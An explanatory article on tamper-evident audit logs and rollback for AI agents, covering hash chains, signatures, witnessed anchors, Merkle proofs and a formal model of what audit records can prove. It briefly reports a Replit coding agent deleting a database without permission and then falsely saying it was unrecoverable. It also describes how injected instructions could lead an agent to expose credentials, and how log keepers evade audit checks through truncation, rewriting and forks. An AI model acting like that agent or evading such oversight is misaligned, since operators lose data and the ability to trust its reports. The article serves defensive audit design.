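# Signed audit logs and rollback for AI agent actions: what tamper detection can guarantee

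## Agent actions, audit logs and undo

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell, a database, an email account or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent edits files, updates records, sends messages and pays bills itself, often taking many steps in a row without anyone checking each one. When a step goes wrong, someone has to work out what happened and, where possible, undo it. An audit log records the agent's actions, which helps people work out what happened, and cryptography can reveal later changes to the log. Rollback returns the systems that the agent changed to an earlier state.

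Audit logs and rollback both predate AI agents. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that file systems, databases and software deployment tools commonly let administrators return to earlier versions. Agents change where the evidence comes from. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an agent's actions may leave no record outside its own log, and the agent often records its own approvals. The law is starting to require such logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act obliges high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", with effect from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about what an agent did.

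### From a tool call to a log entry

A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the address and body of an email to send. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's hosted agent service, describes the harness as the loop that calls the model Claude and routes its tool calls to the right infrastructure. The harness also records what happened during the run, as *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes, and this duty matters more for auditing. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and its harness, and may have had no part in building either the model or the harness.

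In a hypothetical case, a firm's accounts agent makes five tool calls in one afternoon, and the harness logs one entry for each.

| Entry | Action | Where the change lands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits a configuration file | The firm's own file system |
| 2 | Changes a supplier's bank details | The firm's database |
| 3 | Emails the supplier | The supplier's mailbox |
| 4 | Pays an invoice of 4,200 euros | Accounts at the banks |
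| 5 | Deletes an old backup | The firm's own storage |

A useful entry records the time, the tool, the arguments and the result. The arguments matter most in a dispute, because an entry that reads "payment made" without an amount or account number does little to resolve it. Zhao therefore asks for the arguments that determine an action's effect, not just the action's name.

Suppose the new bank details in entry 2 came from a forged letter, so the 4,200 euros went to the wrong account. The supplier wants its money, the firm's insurer wants to know whether anyone approved the change, and both have to start from a log that the firm itself supplies.

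### Hashes, signatures, logs and snapshots

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from data of any size. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, always produces 256 bits. The same input always yields the same hash, but changing one digit yields an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Zhao describes a hash as "a fingerprint that changes if the file does". If the insurer holds the hash of entry 4 and someone later edits 4,200 to 2,400, the edited entry no longer matches. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a person who can replace both the entry and the stored hash can make them match again.

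A digital signature adds the secret, a private key that the signer keeps. The signer publishes a matching public key and uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, usually over its hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message. However, as Shirey (2007) explains for digital certificates in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, anyone can sign any content with some private key, and the reader can detect the forgery only by checking it against the true public key of the claimed issuer. The insurer therefore needs the firm's real public key from a source it trusts. Even then, a valid signature establishes only that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, not that the bytes describe what the agent did.

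In an append-only log, software adds new entries at the end and never changes the old ones. On ordinary storage this is only a rule the software follows, so a person with sufficient access can still edit the file. Designers therefore often link the entries in a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's open-source package of the same name, which does this for agents. The package writes one line per action, and anyone can check the log without a key or an account. Dai and colleagues use "seal" for a hash chain or signature that a log's own writer computes over the log.

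A snapshot is a saved copy of state, such as the supplier database at 9 a.m. A log can record a change without saving the earlier state. Entry 2 may record that the bank details changed, but nobody can restore the old account number unless that entry or a snapshot preserves it.

The accurate term for a digital log is "tamper-evident", which means that changes show. Sellers of logging tools like "tamper-proof", which would mean that nobody can change the record. Shirey defines a tamper-evident component as one that provides evidence of an attempted attack, and keeps "tamper-resistant" for components that offer passive protection against one. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach treat the keeper of the log as wholly untrusted. They consider it impractical to stop the keeper from altering or destroying records, so they aim to detect tampering instead.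 Zhao cites the common claim "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" and lists the claim that logs are tamper-proof among the things that no evidence can establish.

A tamper-evident log exposes tampering only if someone examines it. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the log's keeper knows a particular entry will never be audited, the keeper can alter that entry undetected, so the log is by definition not tamper-evident. A firm that buys a signing tool but never verifies a signature therefore has only part of the safeguard.

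### Who could falsify the record

The value of a seal depends on who might try to break it and what they control. The possible attackers are an outside intruder, the agent, the harness and the operator. The table shows a typical arrangement, though systems differ.

| Party | Write access to the log | Signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | None before a break-in; afterwards, whatever the captured machine or account allows | Any key on the captured machine |
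| Agent | None by design; in practice, any log file within reach of its tools | None by design; exposed if the key sits in the agent's own environment |
| Harness | Yes, as the usual writer | Can use it wherever the log carries the harness's signature |
| Operator | Yes, through control of the machine and the storage | Yes, as the usual owner of the key |

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed the classic case of an intruder, who they assumed would eventually capture the machine that keeps the log. Their method makes it impossible for the intruder to change or destroy earlier entries without detection. The guarantee covers only what the machine logged before its capture, because afterward the intruder controls what it writes.

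The agent belongs on the list even though it only requests actions and the harness writes the log. An agent with a shell can change any file that its account can reach, which may include the log. In the first version of its hosted service, Anthropic put the log, the harness and the agent's working environment in one container. Code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into something Claude read only had to get Claude to look at its own environment to obtain them. Those credentials were access tokens, but a log-signing key in the same place would have been just as exposed. Anthropic later separated the log from both the harness and the working environment, and moved the tokens out of the agent's reach.

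Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. The harness would also compute any seal that a developer added, so they conclude that a seal shows that a record has not changed since it was written, but not that the record is true. Much of what goes wrong at this point may not be deliberate falsification. A harness that drops entries because of a bug misleads the insurer as much as one that somebody rigged, and the seal verifies in both cases. Keeping the private key in separate hardware would prevent a faulty harness from copying the key, but the harness could still submit a false entry and receive a valid signature on it.

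That leaves the operator, who controls the machine, the storage and usually the key, and who often has the most to lose from an honest record. An operator who holds the whole chain can delete an embarrassing day's entries and recompute the seal, as Help Net Security explains, and the file will still be internally consistent. Under an auditing principle that Burke and colleagues trace through standards for financial reporting and card payments, the subject of an audit cannot also be the trusted source of evidence for it. The usual remedy is a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the count of entries and the latest hash, which together form an anchor. If the supplier's auditor holds an anchor that records five entries, the firm cannot later present a chain of four without a mismatch.

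### What it means to put the state back

A case from July 2025 shows the risk of relying on an AI agent's own account of what can be undone. Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent then told him that nobody could restore it. The agent was wrong, and Replit's saved copies, which the company calls "checkpoints", reversed the loss.

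Structural rollback uses the system's own mechanisms to undo an action, without asking the model to repair the damage. The mechanism may be a snapshot, a versioned write that keeps the old value beside the new one, or a recorded inverse operation. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC described to IT Brew an "undo file" that a script can produce as it runs, containing either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. All of these have to be prepared before or during the action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle it examines. The reason it gives is that a system can't roll back an action later unless it recorded what the action affected at the time.

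*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, meaning the text and accumulated information it works from, and the state of the outside world. The system can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off the later part, but it can restore the outside world only in part, depending on the action. An "undo" button that removes the last messages of a session could therefore erase every mention of the 4,200 euros from the agent's context without reversing the payment. The payment and the email are external effects, changes in systems that the operator cannot restore. The operator can only compensate for them, which means taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund.

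*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) favours standard processes for undoing what malfunctioning or hijacked agents do, but warns of moral hazard, because people may oversee their agents less carefully if whoever runs the rollback service bears the cost. The warning seems fair for services that many firms share, but has less force where the operator pays for its own restores.

A successful restore can still do harm, so a rollback needs a standard of correctness. A working definition of rollback integrity is that, after a rollback, the state in scope equals the recorded earlier state, nothing else has changed, and the log still contains records of both the action and its undoing. Neither this term nor "structural rollback" appears to have a settled definition in the literature. The closest use is narrower. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) defines "attended-state rollback integrity" for the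 cache in which a model keeps its processed version of a conversation. After an aborted step, the cache should match what a fresh reading of the surviving transcript would produce. In all 63 of the paper's checks on systems that retained the cache, the marked material had been removed from the text fed to the model but remained in the cache.

The work of Burke and colleagues is closer in substance. They require a secure rollback system to prevent unauthorised returns to old data, to complete each change of state fully or not at all, and to bind who made a change, and why, to exactly what changed and when. The first requirement reflects a second meaning of "rollback". In a "rollback attack", as security researchers use the term, someone who controls the storage feeds a system old data that still passes its authenticity checks. A rollback used for repair looks technically much like this attack,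 except that the repair is authorised and the authorisation is recorded.

In the accounts case, suppose the firm undoes entry 2 by restoring the whole supplier database from the nine o'clock snapshot. The old bank details return, but if a clerk corrected another supplier's address at noon, the restore erases that correction too. The rollback then fails the working definition's condition that nothing else has changed. If the log is stored in the same database, the restore also removes the afternoon's log entries, including the one that explains why the restore was needed.

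### Three questions for the evidence

Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered an entry since the harness wrote it. Seals and anchors address this.

A log is complete if every action that took place has an entry, and true if each entry matches what took place. Zhao observes that financial auditors already test these separately, checking whether recorded events occurred and whether every event reached the books. A log that nobody has tampered with can still be both incomplete and false. To check, the insurer needs a second writer, a component that keeps its own record of the same actions and that neither the agent nor the harness controls. For entry 4, the bank's statement could serve as the second record.

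Whether the operator can undo entries 1 and 2 depends on what the firm saved beforehand, and entry 5 may have deleted the copy needed to do so. Restoring a snapshot of the firm's systems cannot reverse entries 3 and 4, because the email is in the supplier's mailbox and the money is in someone else's account.

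## What hashes and signatures prove about a log

A month after the payment, the insurer receives the accounts agent's log as a file with five entries. If the file is a plain list, the insurer cannot tell whether anyone has edited it. Cryptographers have several ways to make edits detectable, most of which were developed to fix a weakness in an earlier method.

### Hash chains

A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before, follows a simple formula. If eᵢ is the entry at position i, hᵢ is the chain's hash at that point and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, then

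hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The hash h₁ covers entry 1, h₂ covers entries 1 and 2, and h₅ depends on all five.

Suppose someone changes the text of the email in entry 3. When the insurer recomputes H(h₂, e₃), the result no longer matches the h₃ in the file. If the person also replaces h₃, the mismatch moves to h₄, which the harness computed from the old h₃. Inserting or swapping entries causes the same kind of mismatch.

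The technique grew out of earlier work on proving the date of a digital document. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed procedures that make it infeasible to back-date or forward-date a document, even if the time-stamping service colludes. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) credits them with introducing a chain of hashes that fixes the order of a growing set of documents.

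A chain cannot reveal that entries were deleted from its end. If someone deletes entries 4 and 5, the hashes h₁ to h₃ still match, because the harness computed them before the payment. The insurer sees a valid three-entry log with no record of the payment.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, found this weakness when they tested a prototype log for agents. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events, and the hash chain revealed the change at nine of them, missing only the one at the final entry. In their format, each entry stores only the hash of its predecessor, so no hash covers the last entry until another is added. The 90 percent detection rate depends on which ten positions they chose and doesn't measure how often a real attack would succeed, since an intruder who wants to hide a recent action will target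 the end of the log.

Hashing requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can alter entry 4 and recompute h₄ and h₅. The prototype took about 48 microseconds to record and chain one entry, and at that speed rebuilding all 10,000 would take about half a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues left the later hashes unchanged when they edited an entry. If they had recomputed them, the chain alone would not have revealed the edit. An unsigned chain therefore detects accidents and careless edits, but it detects a determined editor's changes only if the reader already has the latest hash from another source.

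### Signatures and stolen keys

The harness can add signatures to keep outsiders from recomputing the chain. If it signs each entry separately, an edited entry fails verification, and nobody without the private key can create a valid new one. But if someone removes entry 2 and its signature, the other four signatures remain valid, in any order. Including a sequence number in each signed entry would expose gaps and swaps, but not entries removed from the end.

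If we sign the chain's hash instead of the entry, one signature on h₅ covers all five entries, because h₅ depends on all of them. Schneier and Kelsey use the same property in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of their paper on audit logs, to let someone verify a log remotely by authenticating a single hash. Numbered signatures would detect edits almost as well. The chain's main advantage is therefore that a 32-byte hash can represent a log of any length, so it is practical to give that hash to an outsider.

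A signed chain protects the log under three assumptions: only the harness can use the private key, the insurer has the right public key, and nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. Even then, someone can delete entries from the end of the log without the key. The harness signed h₃ when it wrote entry 3, and that signature remains valid after someone deletes entries 4 and 5.

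If the signing key leaks, even entries written before the leak can be forged. A thief who obtains the key in December can change an entry from January, recompute every later hash and sign them all again. The insurer cannot distinguish a signature made in January from one made in December with the same key. The harness needs the key for every entry, so an intruder with administrator rights on the machine can often read it from memory. The operator usually has the key already and can rewrite the log in the same way.

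### Forward-secure keys

A system can limit the damage from a stolen key by changing the key after every entry and erasing the old one. Such a system is forward-secure, meaning that the current key does not help anyone forge earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits Bellare and Yee's 1997 work with first defining this property for audit logs.

Schneier and Kelsey's version uses a message authentication code (MAC), a check value that works like a signature except that the same secret key both creates and verifies it. The logging machine starts with a key K₁, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it then does the following:

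1. It extends the hash chain to hᵢ.
2. It computes a MAC on hᵢ with the current key Kᵢ and stores it beside the entry.
3. It hashes Kᵢ, together with a fixed label, to get the next key Kᵢ₊₁.
4. It erases Kᵢ for good.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after entry 3 and finds K₄. Because the hash function can't be reversed, the intruder cannot recover K₁, K₂ or K₃, and so cannot produce a valid MAC for an altered version of the first three entries. The trusted machine kept K₁, so it can derive every later key and check every MAC. But the intruder can write anything from entry 4 onwards. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that an intruder who arrives after the machine has written entry 3 but before it has replaced the key obtains K₃, which leaves entry 3 unprotected too.

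Anyone who can verify a log that uses MACs can also forge it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) extended the method to public-key cryptography, so the insurer could check the entries without holding a secret that would let it forge new ones.

All of these schemes depend on the machine erasing its old keys. That is a reasonable assumption if the machine works as intended until an intruder arrives, but a poor one about an operator, who controls the machine from the start and can save a copy of K₁. Routine backups can also preserve old keys by accident, since a snapshot of the whole machine at 9 a.m. includes the 9 a.m. key. Forward security therefore helps the firm against intruders but does little for an insurer who suspects the firm.

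It also does not protect the end of the log. Ma and Tsudik call deleting the latest entries a truncation attack, and consider it realistic because an intruder will want to remove the entries from just before the break-in. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an intruder who cuts the log back to entry 2 cannot add a valid third entry or a valid closing record, because both would need the erased K₃. But the intruder can leave the shortened log as it is, and the trusted machine will not detect the deletion unless it can check the number of entries against an expected count.

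Ma and Tsudik found another problem. In the original scheme, an assistant auditor checks the hash chain and asks the trusted machine to check only the last MAC, on the assumption that it covers everything before it. That assumption fails if someone has stolen the last key. Suppose the intruder who holds K₄ edits entry 2 and recomputes the chain, leaves the old MACs on entries 2 and 3, and writes entry 4 with a valid MAC. The log passes because the chain is consistent and the last MAC is correct. Only a check of every MAC would reveal that those on entries 2 and 3 no longer match.

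Ma and Tsudik's own design combines each new signature with the previous ones into a single running signature and erases the separate ones. An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds one value that covers all five entries. To cut the log back to entry 3, the intruder would need the running signature from that point, which the machine has overwritten. However, anyone who wants to verify a single entry has to verify the whole log. Storing the separate signatures as well would avoid this, but would make truncation possible again unless the scheme has a further extension that they describe elsewhere. A backup made after entry 3 still contains the running signature from that moment, so anyone who restores it has a shorter log that verifies. To rule this out, the insurer needs to learn the log's length from a source that the firm cannot edit.

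### Anchors and the exposed interval

Preventing deletion, rather than just detecting it, requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or paper. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. If the logging machine always had a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, it could send every entry there. An anchor provides some of the same protection with far less data.

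Suppose the supplier's auditor is the witness and holds an anchor with the count 5 and the hash h₅. A shortened log would have the wrong count. If the firm presents five entries but changes the bank details in entry 2, the recomputed final hash will not match h₅. Owning the signing key no longer helps, because the firm would have to find different entries with the same final hash, which is infeasible. The auditor can act as witness without seeing the bank details or the email.

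Anchors also make back-dating harder. Suppose the auditor received an anchor for the first three entries at 14:00 and another for the first five at 14:10. Once the dispute begins, the firm wants to add a manager's approval dated 13:50. It cannot insert the approval among the first five entries without changing a hash that the auditor already holds. It can only add the approval as entry 6 or later, where the date would look odd.

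A printed newspaper can also serve as a witness. The firm Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts shows 2018 photographs of Haber with the chain's current hash in a copy of *The New York Times*. Anyone rewriting that chain would also have to replace the printed copies.

Anchors don't protect entries written since the last one. If an agent logs 6 actions a minute and anchors are 10 minutes apart, it writes 60 entries between anchors. Someone with the key can rewrite up to 60 entries without detection just before the next anchor. All five of the accounts agent's entries could fall between two anchors.

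Anchoring more often shortens the interval, and the cost depends on the witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues send their anchors to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. They estimated the price of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event a second.

| Events per anchor | Exposed interval | Cost on the main Ethereum network | Cost on a cheaper secondary network |
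|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures are only illustrative because they combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices. Still, cost seems unlikely to stop anyone from anchoring every minute or so on the cheaper network. Uneven workloads are a bigger difficulty. An agent that suddenly takes 300 actions a minute writes 3,000 entries in a 10-minute interval. Anchoring after a fixed number of entries as well as after a fixed time would limit how many entries accumulate between anchors, and the harness could also request an anchor immediately after any payment.

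The operator may also delay anchors. If the firm skips the anchor due at 14:10, it can alter the log until the next one and blame the network for the gap. The witness needs to know when each anchor is due and treat a late one as a warning. Bindschaedler and colleagues list strategic delay among the limits of their system and say that countering it requires someone to watch for it.

The guarantee assumes that the witness does not collude with the operator, keeps the anchors and will give them to the insurer when asked. It also covers only detection. If the firm deletes entries 4 and 5 and no other copy exists, the insurer can tell from the anchor that two entries are missing, but not what they contained.

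### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking a hash chain becomes slow when the log is long. To show the supplier that entry 4 belongs to the anchored log, the firm has to hand over every later entry up to the anchor, including any about other customers. Crosby and Wallach calculated that in a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event is present would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. Their design needs about 3 kilobytes because it arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree.

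A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, which is the root. For the five entries, L1 to L5 are the hashes of the individual entries, and every other node is the hash of the two nodes below it:

```
              R5
            /    \
        N1234     L5
        /    \
     N12      N34
     /  \     /  \
   L1    L2 L3    L4
```

The root R5 depends on every entry, as h₅ did in the chain, so it can replace the latest hash in the anchor. Checking one entry takes less data than it did with the chain. For entry 4, the firm gives the supplier the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes L3, N12 and L5. The supplier hashes the entry to get L4, combines L3 and L4 into N34, combines N12 and N34 into N1234, and combines N1234 and L5 into R5. If the result equals the root in the auditor's anchor, entry 4 was in the log.

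Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. Crosby and Wallach's proofs are longer partly because they contain up to two hashes for each level of the tree.

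A consistency proof lets a witness check that the log it sees now still begins with the log it saw earlier. Suppose the auditor is the witness, and its first anchor covered three entries, with a root R3 that combines N12 and L3. When the firm submits R5, it also supplies N12, L3, L4 and L5. The auditor first combines N12 and L3 and checks that the result is R3. It then combines L3 and L4 into N34, combines that with N12 and L5 as before, and checks that the result is R5. Since N12 and L3 appear in both calculations, the first three entries must be the same in both logs. If the firm had altered entry 2, N12 would have changed, and no set of hashes could satisfy both checks. After a successful check, the auditor can discard the old anchor.

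A hash chain can provide the same assurance, but the auditor has to receive every entry between the two anchors. That is hardly a burden when there are 60 entries per interval and the auditor is allowed to read them all. Crosby and Wallach accept hash chains when log volume is low or every auditor already receives every event. A tree is more useful if the log is very large or outsiders may see only some of it.

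Crosby and Wallach also show how to use a tree to prove that a query's answer is complete. Each node stores a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment, and the hashes cover these summaries too. If the insurer asks for all payments above 1,000 euros, the firm can omit any branch whose largest payment is 1,000 euros or less, and the insurer can check that it omitted nothing else. The logging program has to set the type of summary when it creates the log. The proof doesn't cover payments that the harness never recorded.

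A Merkle tree is no harder to rebuild than a chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, adding a tree raised detection of edits and deletions from 90 to 100 percent, because the stored hashes for each batch also covered its last entry. That result depends on the attacker leaving the stored hashes alone. Zhang states that someone with full administrative control of the machine can rebuild the tree, and that the system does not defend against this. If the firm supplies the root itself, proofs against that root show only that the firm's file is consistent.

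### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these proofs is in web security. When a browser opens a secure website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Certification authorities issue these certificates, and a careless or compromised authority can issue a site's certificate to someone who does not own the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of certificates. Anyone can search the logs for suspect certificates and audit the logs themselves.

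A log in this system can issue a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. The IETF draft specification *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) treats failure to provide the proof as evidence that the log is not operating correctly. Because the check can happen later, a slow network does not hold up the browser. An agent's harness could similarly send the hash of each entry to an outside log and get back a signed receipt. If the outside log later dropped the entry for the 4,200 euros, the receipt would expose the omission.

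But Certificate Transparency also depends on pressure from browsers. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers and other clients to eventually refuse certificates that do not appear in a log, which would force certificate authorities to log them. The accounts agent's bank puts no such pressure on the firm, because it pays an invoice whether or not the firm has logged the payment. A firm's log is also mostly private, so far fewer people can check it for suspicious entries.

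### One operator, two logs

Suppose the firm tells its insurer that a manager approved the new bank details, and tells the supplier that nobody did. It keeps two versions of the log, one with the approval in entry 2 and one without. The hashes differ from that entry onwards, but each version is a valid chain with genuine signatures. Researchers call this equivocation, or a fork. Neither the insurer nor the supplier can detect it by examining only the log they received.

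The insurer and the supplier's auditor can detect that the firm has signed two histories by comparing their signed anchors. If both anchors cover five entries but have different hashes, either party can show them to a court as evidence of the two histories, provided that nobody had stolen the firm's key. If the anchors cover different numbers of entries, say three and five, the parties ask the firm for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce if the histories differ in the first three entries.

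Crosby and Wallach make this exchange part of their design. Whoever adds an event to the log receives a signed root and must immediately pass it to the auditors, who compare roots from different sources. Alternatively, the log's operator publishes each root where everyone sees the same one. At least one auditor has to be honest and receive roots from more than one side of the dispute. Two honest witnesses who never communicate could hold anchors for different versions of the log indefinitely.

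Auditors can check only some of the roots if the operator cannot predict which ones they will skip. If they check one in ten at random, an operator who tampers 20 times, each time in a way that only one root would expose, has about a 12 percent chance of going undetected. An operator who tampers only once this way has a 90 percent chance. Random checks therefore work well for catching repeated tampering, but auditors need to check every root when the dispute is over a single payment.

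Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten forks to test their prototype, which detected none of them without anchors to compare against and all ten with anchors. With anchors, success was almost guaranteed, since a different history yields a different root. It is harder to ensure that everyone looks up the same anchors. The design treats the earliest anchor for each interval as the real one, but a verifier must first learn which blockchain account belongs to the operator. That information comes from outside the blockchain, for example from a statement that the operator signs. If the firm gave the insurer and the supplier different account details, each would find anchors that matched the version of the log it had received.

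Schneier and Kelsey suggested that organisations witness each other's logs. Two logging machines exchange their latest hashes, and each records the other's in its own log. If the supplier's agent had recorded the firm's latest hash when the email in entry 3 arrived, the firm could not later change entries 1 to 3 without contradicting the supplier's log. With many such exchanges, rewriting one log unnoticed would require changing several others, some held by people with opposing interests.

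### Which alterations each mechanism reveals

In the table, "Yes" means checking the log reveals the alteration. In the first four rows, the person altering the log can write to the file but has no key. In the fifth row, that person has the current signing key, and in the last row, the operator signs both versions. The final column covers only entries up to the latest anchor. Replacing the chain with a Merkle tree makes the checks shorter but does not change the answers.

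| Alteration | Unsigned chain | Entries signed separately | Signed chain | Forward-secure chain | Chain with anchors at a witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Unless someone recomputes the later hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the verifier checks every entry | Yes |
| Insertion | Unless someone recomputes the later hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the verifier checks every entry | Yes |
| Reordering | Unless someone recomputes the later hashes | Only with signed entry numbers | Yes | Yes, if the verifier checks every entry | Yes |
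| Truncation | No | No | No | Only with a running signature and no older copy | Yes |
| Full rewrite with the key | No | No | No | Only for entries before the theft, if the machine erased the old keys | Yes |
| Two versions | No | No | No | No | Only if witnesses compare anchors |

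## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

Suppose the agent makes the 4,200-euro payment that should be entry 4, but the harness records only the other four actions. It numbers them 1 to 4, chains and signs them, and sends the supplier's auditor an anchor with the count 4 and the latest hash. When the insurer checks the file a month later, the payment appears only on the bank statement. The hashes and the anchor still match and the signatures are valid, because nobody has altered the file.

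An auditor can use an anchor to detect a deleted entry, but not an action that was never logged. Zhao builds a small formal model of this problem and proves what an auditor can and cannot conclude from a given set of records.

### Claims, writers and verdicts

An audit in this model starts from a claim, and the parties must agree on four things before reading any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the claim could be that every payment the accounts agent made that afternoon met version 2 of the firm's payment policy, which requires a manager to first approve the amount and the receiving account. The records would be the agent's log, the log of a separate approval system and the bank statement. A claim such as "Our agent is safe" is inadequate because it doesn't specify these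 things.

An auditor checking a claim that an agent followed a policy can reach three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should hold the approval must also be complete for the period. The claim is supported only if there is evidence that the records capture every action in scope and each action conforms. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

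The proofs depend on assumptions about who writes each record. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. This party may omit actions but never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. An approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account is assumed to come from the account's holder.

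Zhao uses "world" to mean one possible history of the period together with the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false.

### Two histories with the same log

The central lemma concerns two worlds that leave an auditor with the same records. If the claim holds in one and fails in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The proof takes three steps:

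1. The rule reads only the records, so it gives both worlds the same verdict.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim fails, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it holds.
3. Only "undecidable" is left.

In one case, the accounts agent takes four actions and pays nobody, so no payment breaks the policy and the claim about payments is true. In another, it takes the same four actions and also pays 4,200 euros without approval, but the harness leaves the payment out of the log. The two logs can be identical, including their signatures, so an insurer who has only the log cannot tell which case occurred.

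Contradicting a claim is easier than supporting one. Suppose the policy requires an approval for every action in scope, and the records show such an action. Suppose also that the approval log is complete for the relevant period but contains no approval covering that action. Zhao's proposition is that "contradicted" is then correct in every situation that could have produced these records. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions. It had no approval, because a complete log would contain one and the audited party could not have removed it. A single violation makes a claim about all actions false, even if the records have gaps elsewhere.

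The insurer could therefore disprove the firm's claim without the firm's log if the bank's records identify the agent as the payer and the approval log is complete. The bank statement alone would show only that the payment took place.

### What it takes to support a claim

Three corollaries give conditions under which a sound rule can never return "supported". The corollary on coverage applies when a violating action could be added to any world without changing the independent records that the rule reads. This is always true if the rule reads only the audited party's own log. If the claim already fails in a given world, "supported" is wrong. If the claim holds, a violating action could be added and the audited party could omit it from the log. The claim would then fail, but the records would be the same as before, so by the lemma the rule has to return "undecidable".

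The corollary on authorization concerns policies that require a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect. It applies when the independent records do not show such an approval for some action. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, there is a twin world in which nobody gave that approval but the evidence is the same. The independent records can be the same because they did not show the approval, and the audited party's log can be the same because the model rules out invented actions but not worthless records of approval, so the lemma applies again.

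This corollary also covers approvals that omit a relevant detail, which is how the accounts agent's payment could go wrong even with a real approval. If the manager approved "4,200 euros to the supplier" and the approval system did not store the account number, its record is the same whether the manager saw the old account or the one in the forged letter. Zhao warns that asking a person to confirm every action separately may invite automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes, and prefers one approval for a defined batch, which an auditor can still check.

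The last corollary separates integrity from completeness. Under the same premise as the corollary on coverage, no combination of signatures, hash chains and outside anchors over the audited party's entries can justify "supported". An omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor their anchor, so every check passes whether or not the action happened. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the omitted action was never submitted to it.

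These results set a very high standard for support, since a sound rule must not be wrong in any possible world. Financial auditors work with samples and disregard errors too small to matter, but Zhao considers neither practice. The corollaries rule out proof from a log alone, but the log can still be evidence. If the accounts agent's log has matched the bank statement every month for three years, the insurer has some reason to trust it this month too.

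### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented teaching example, for which nobody ran an agent. A firm's document agent reads a folder, summarises it and emails documents. The policy requires each external email with an attachment to fall within a grant, which is a permission that an authorization server issues and a signed-in person approves before the email is sent. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes its own log, the server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs each delivery and computes the hash of each attachment. The claim is that every such email in March met the policy.

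| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash | Meets the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface; the server's complete log contains no grant | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable |
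| Fourth email | The gateway shows a delivery from the agent's account; the agent's log has no entry and the server has no grant | Undecidable |

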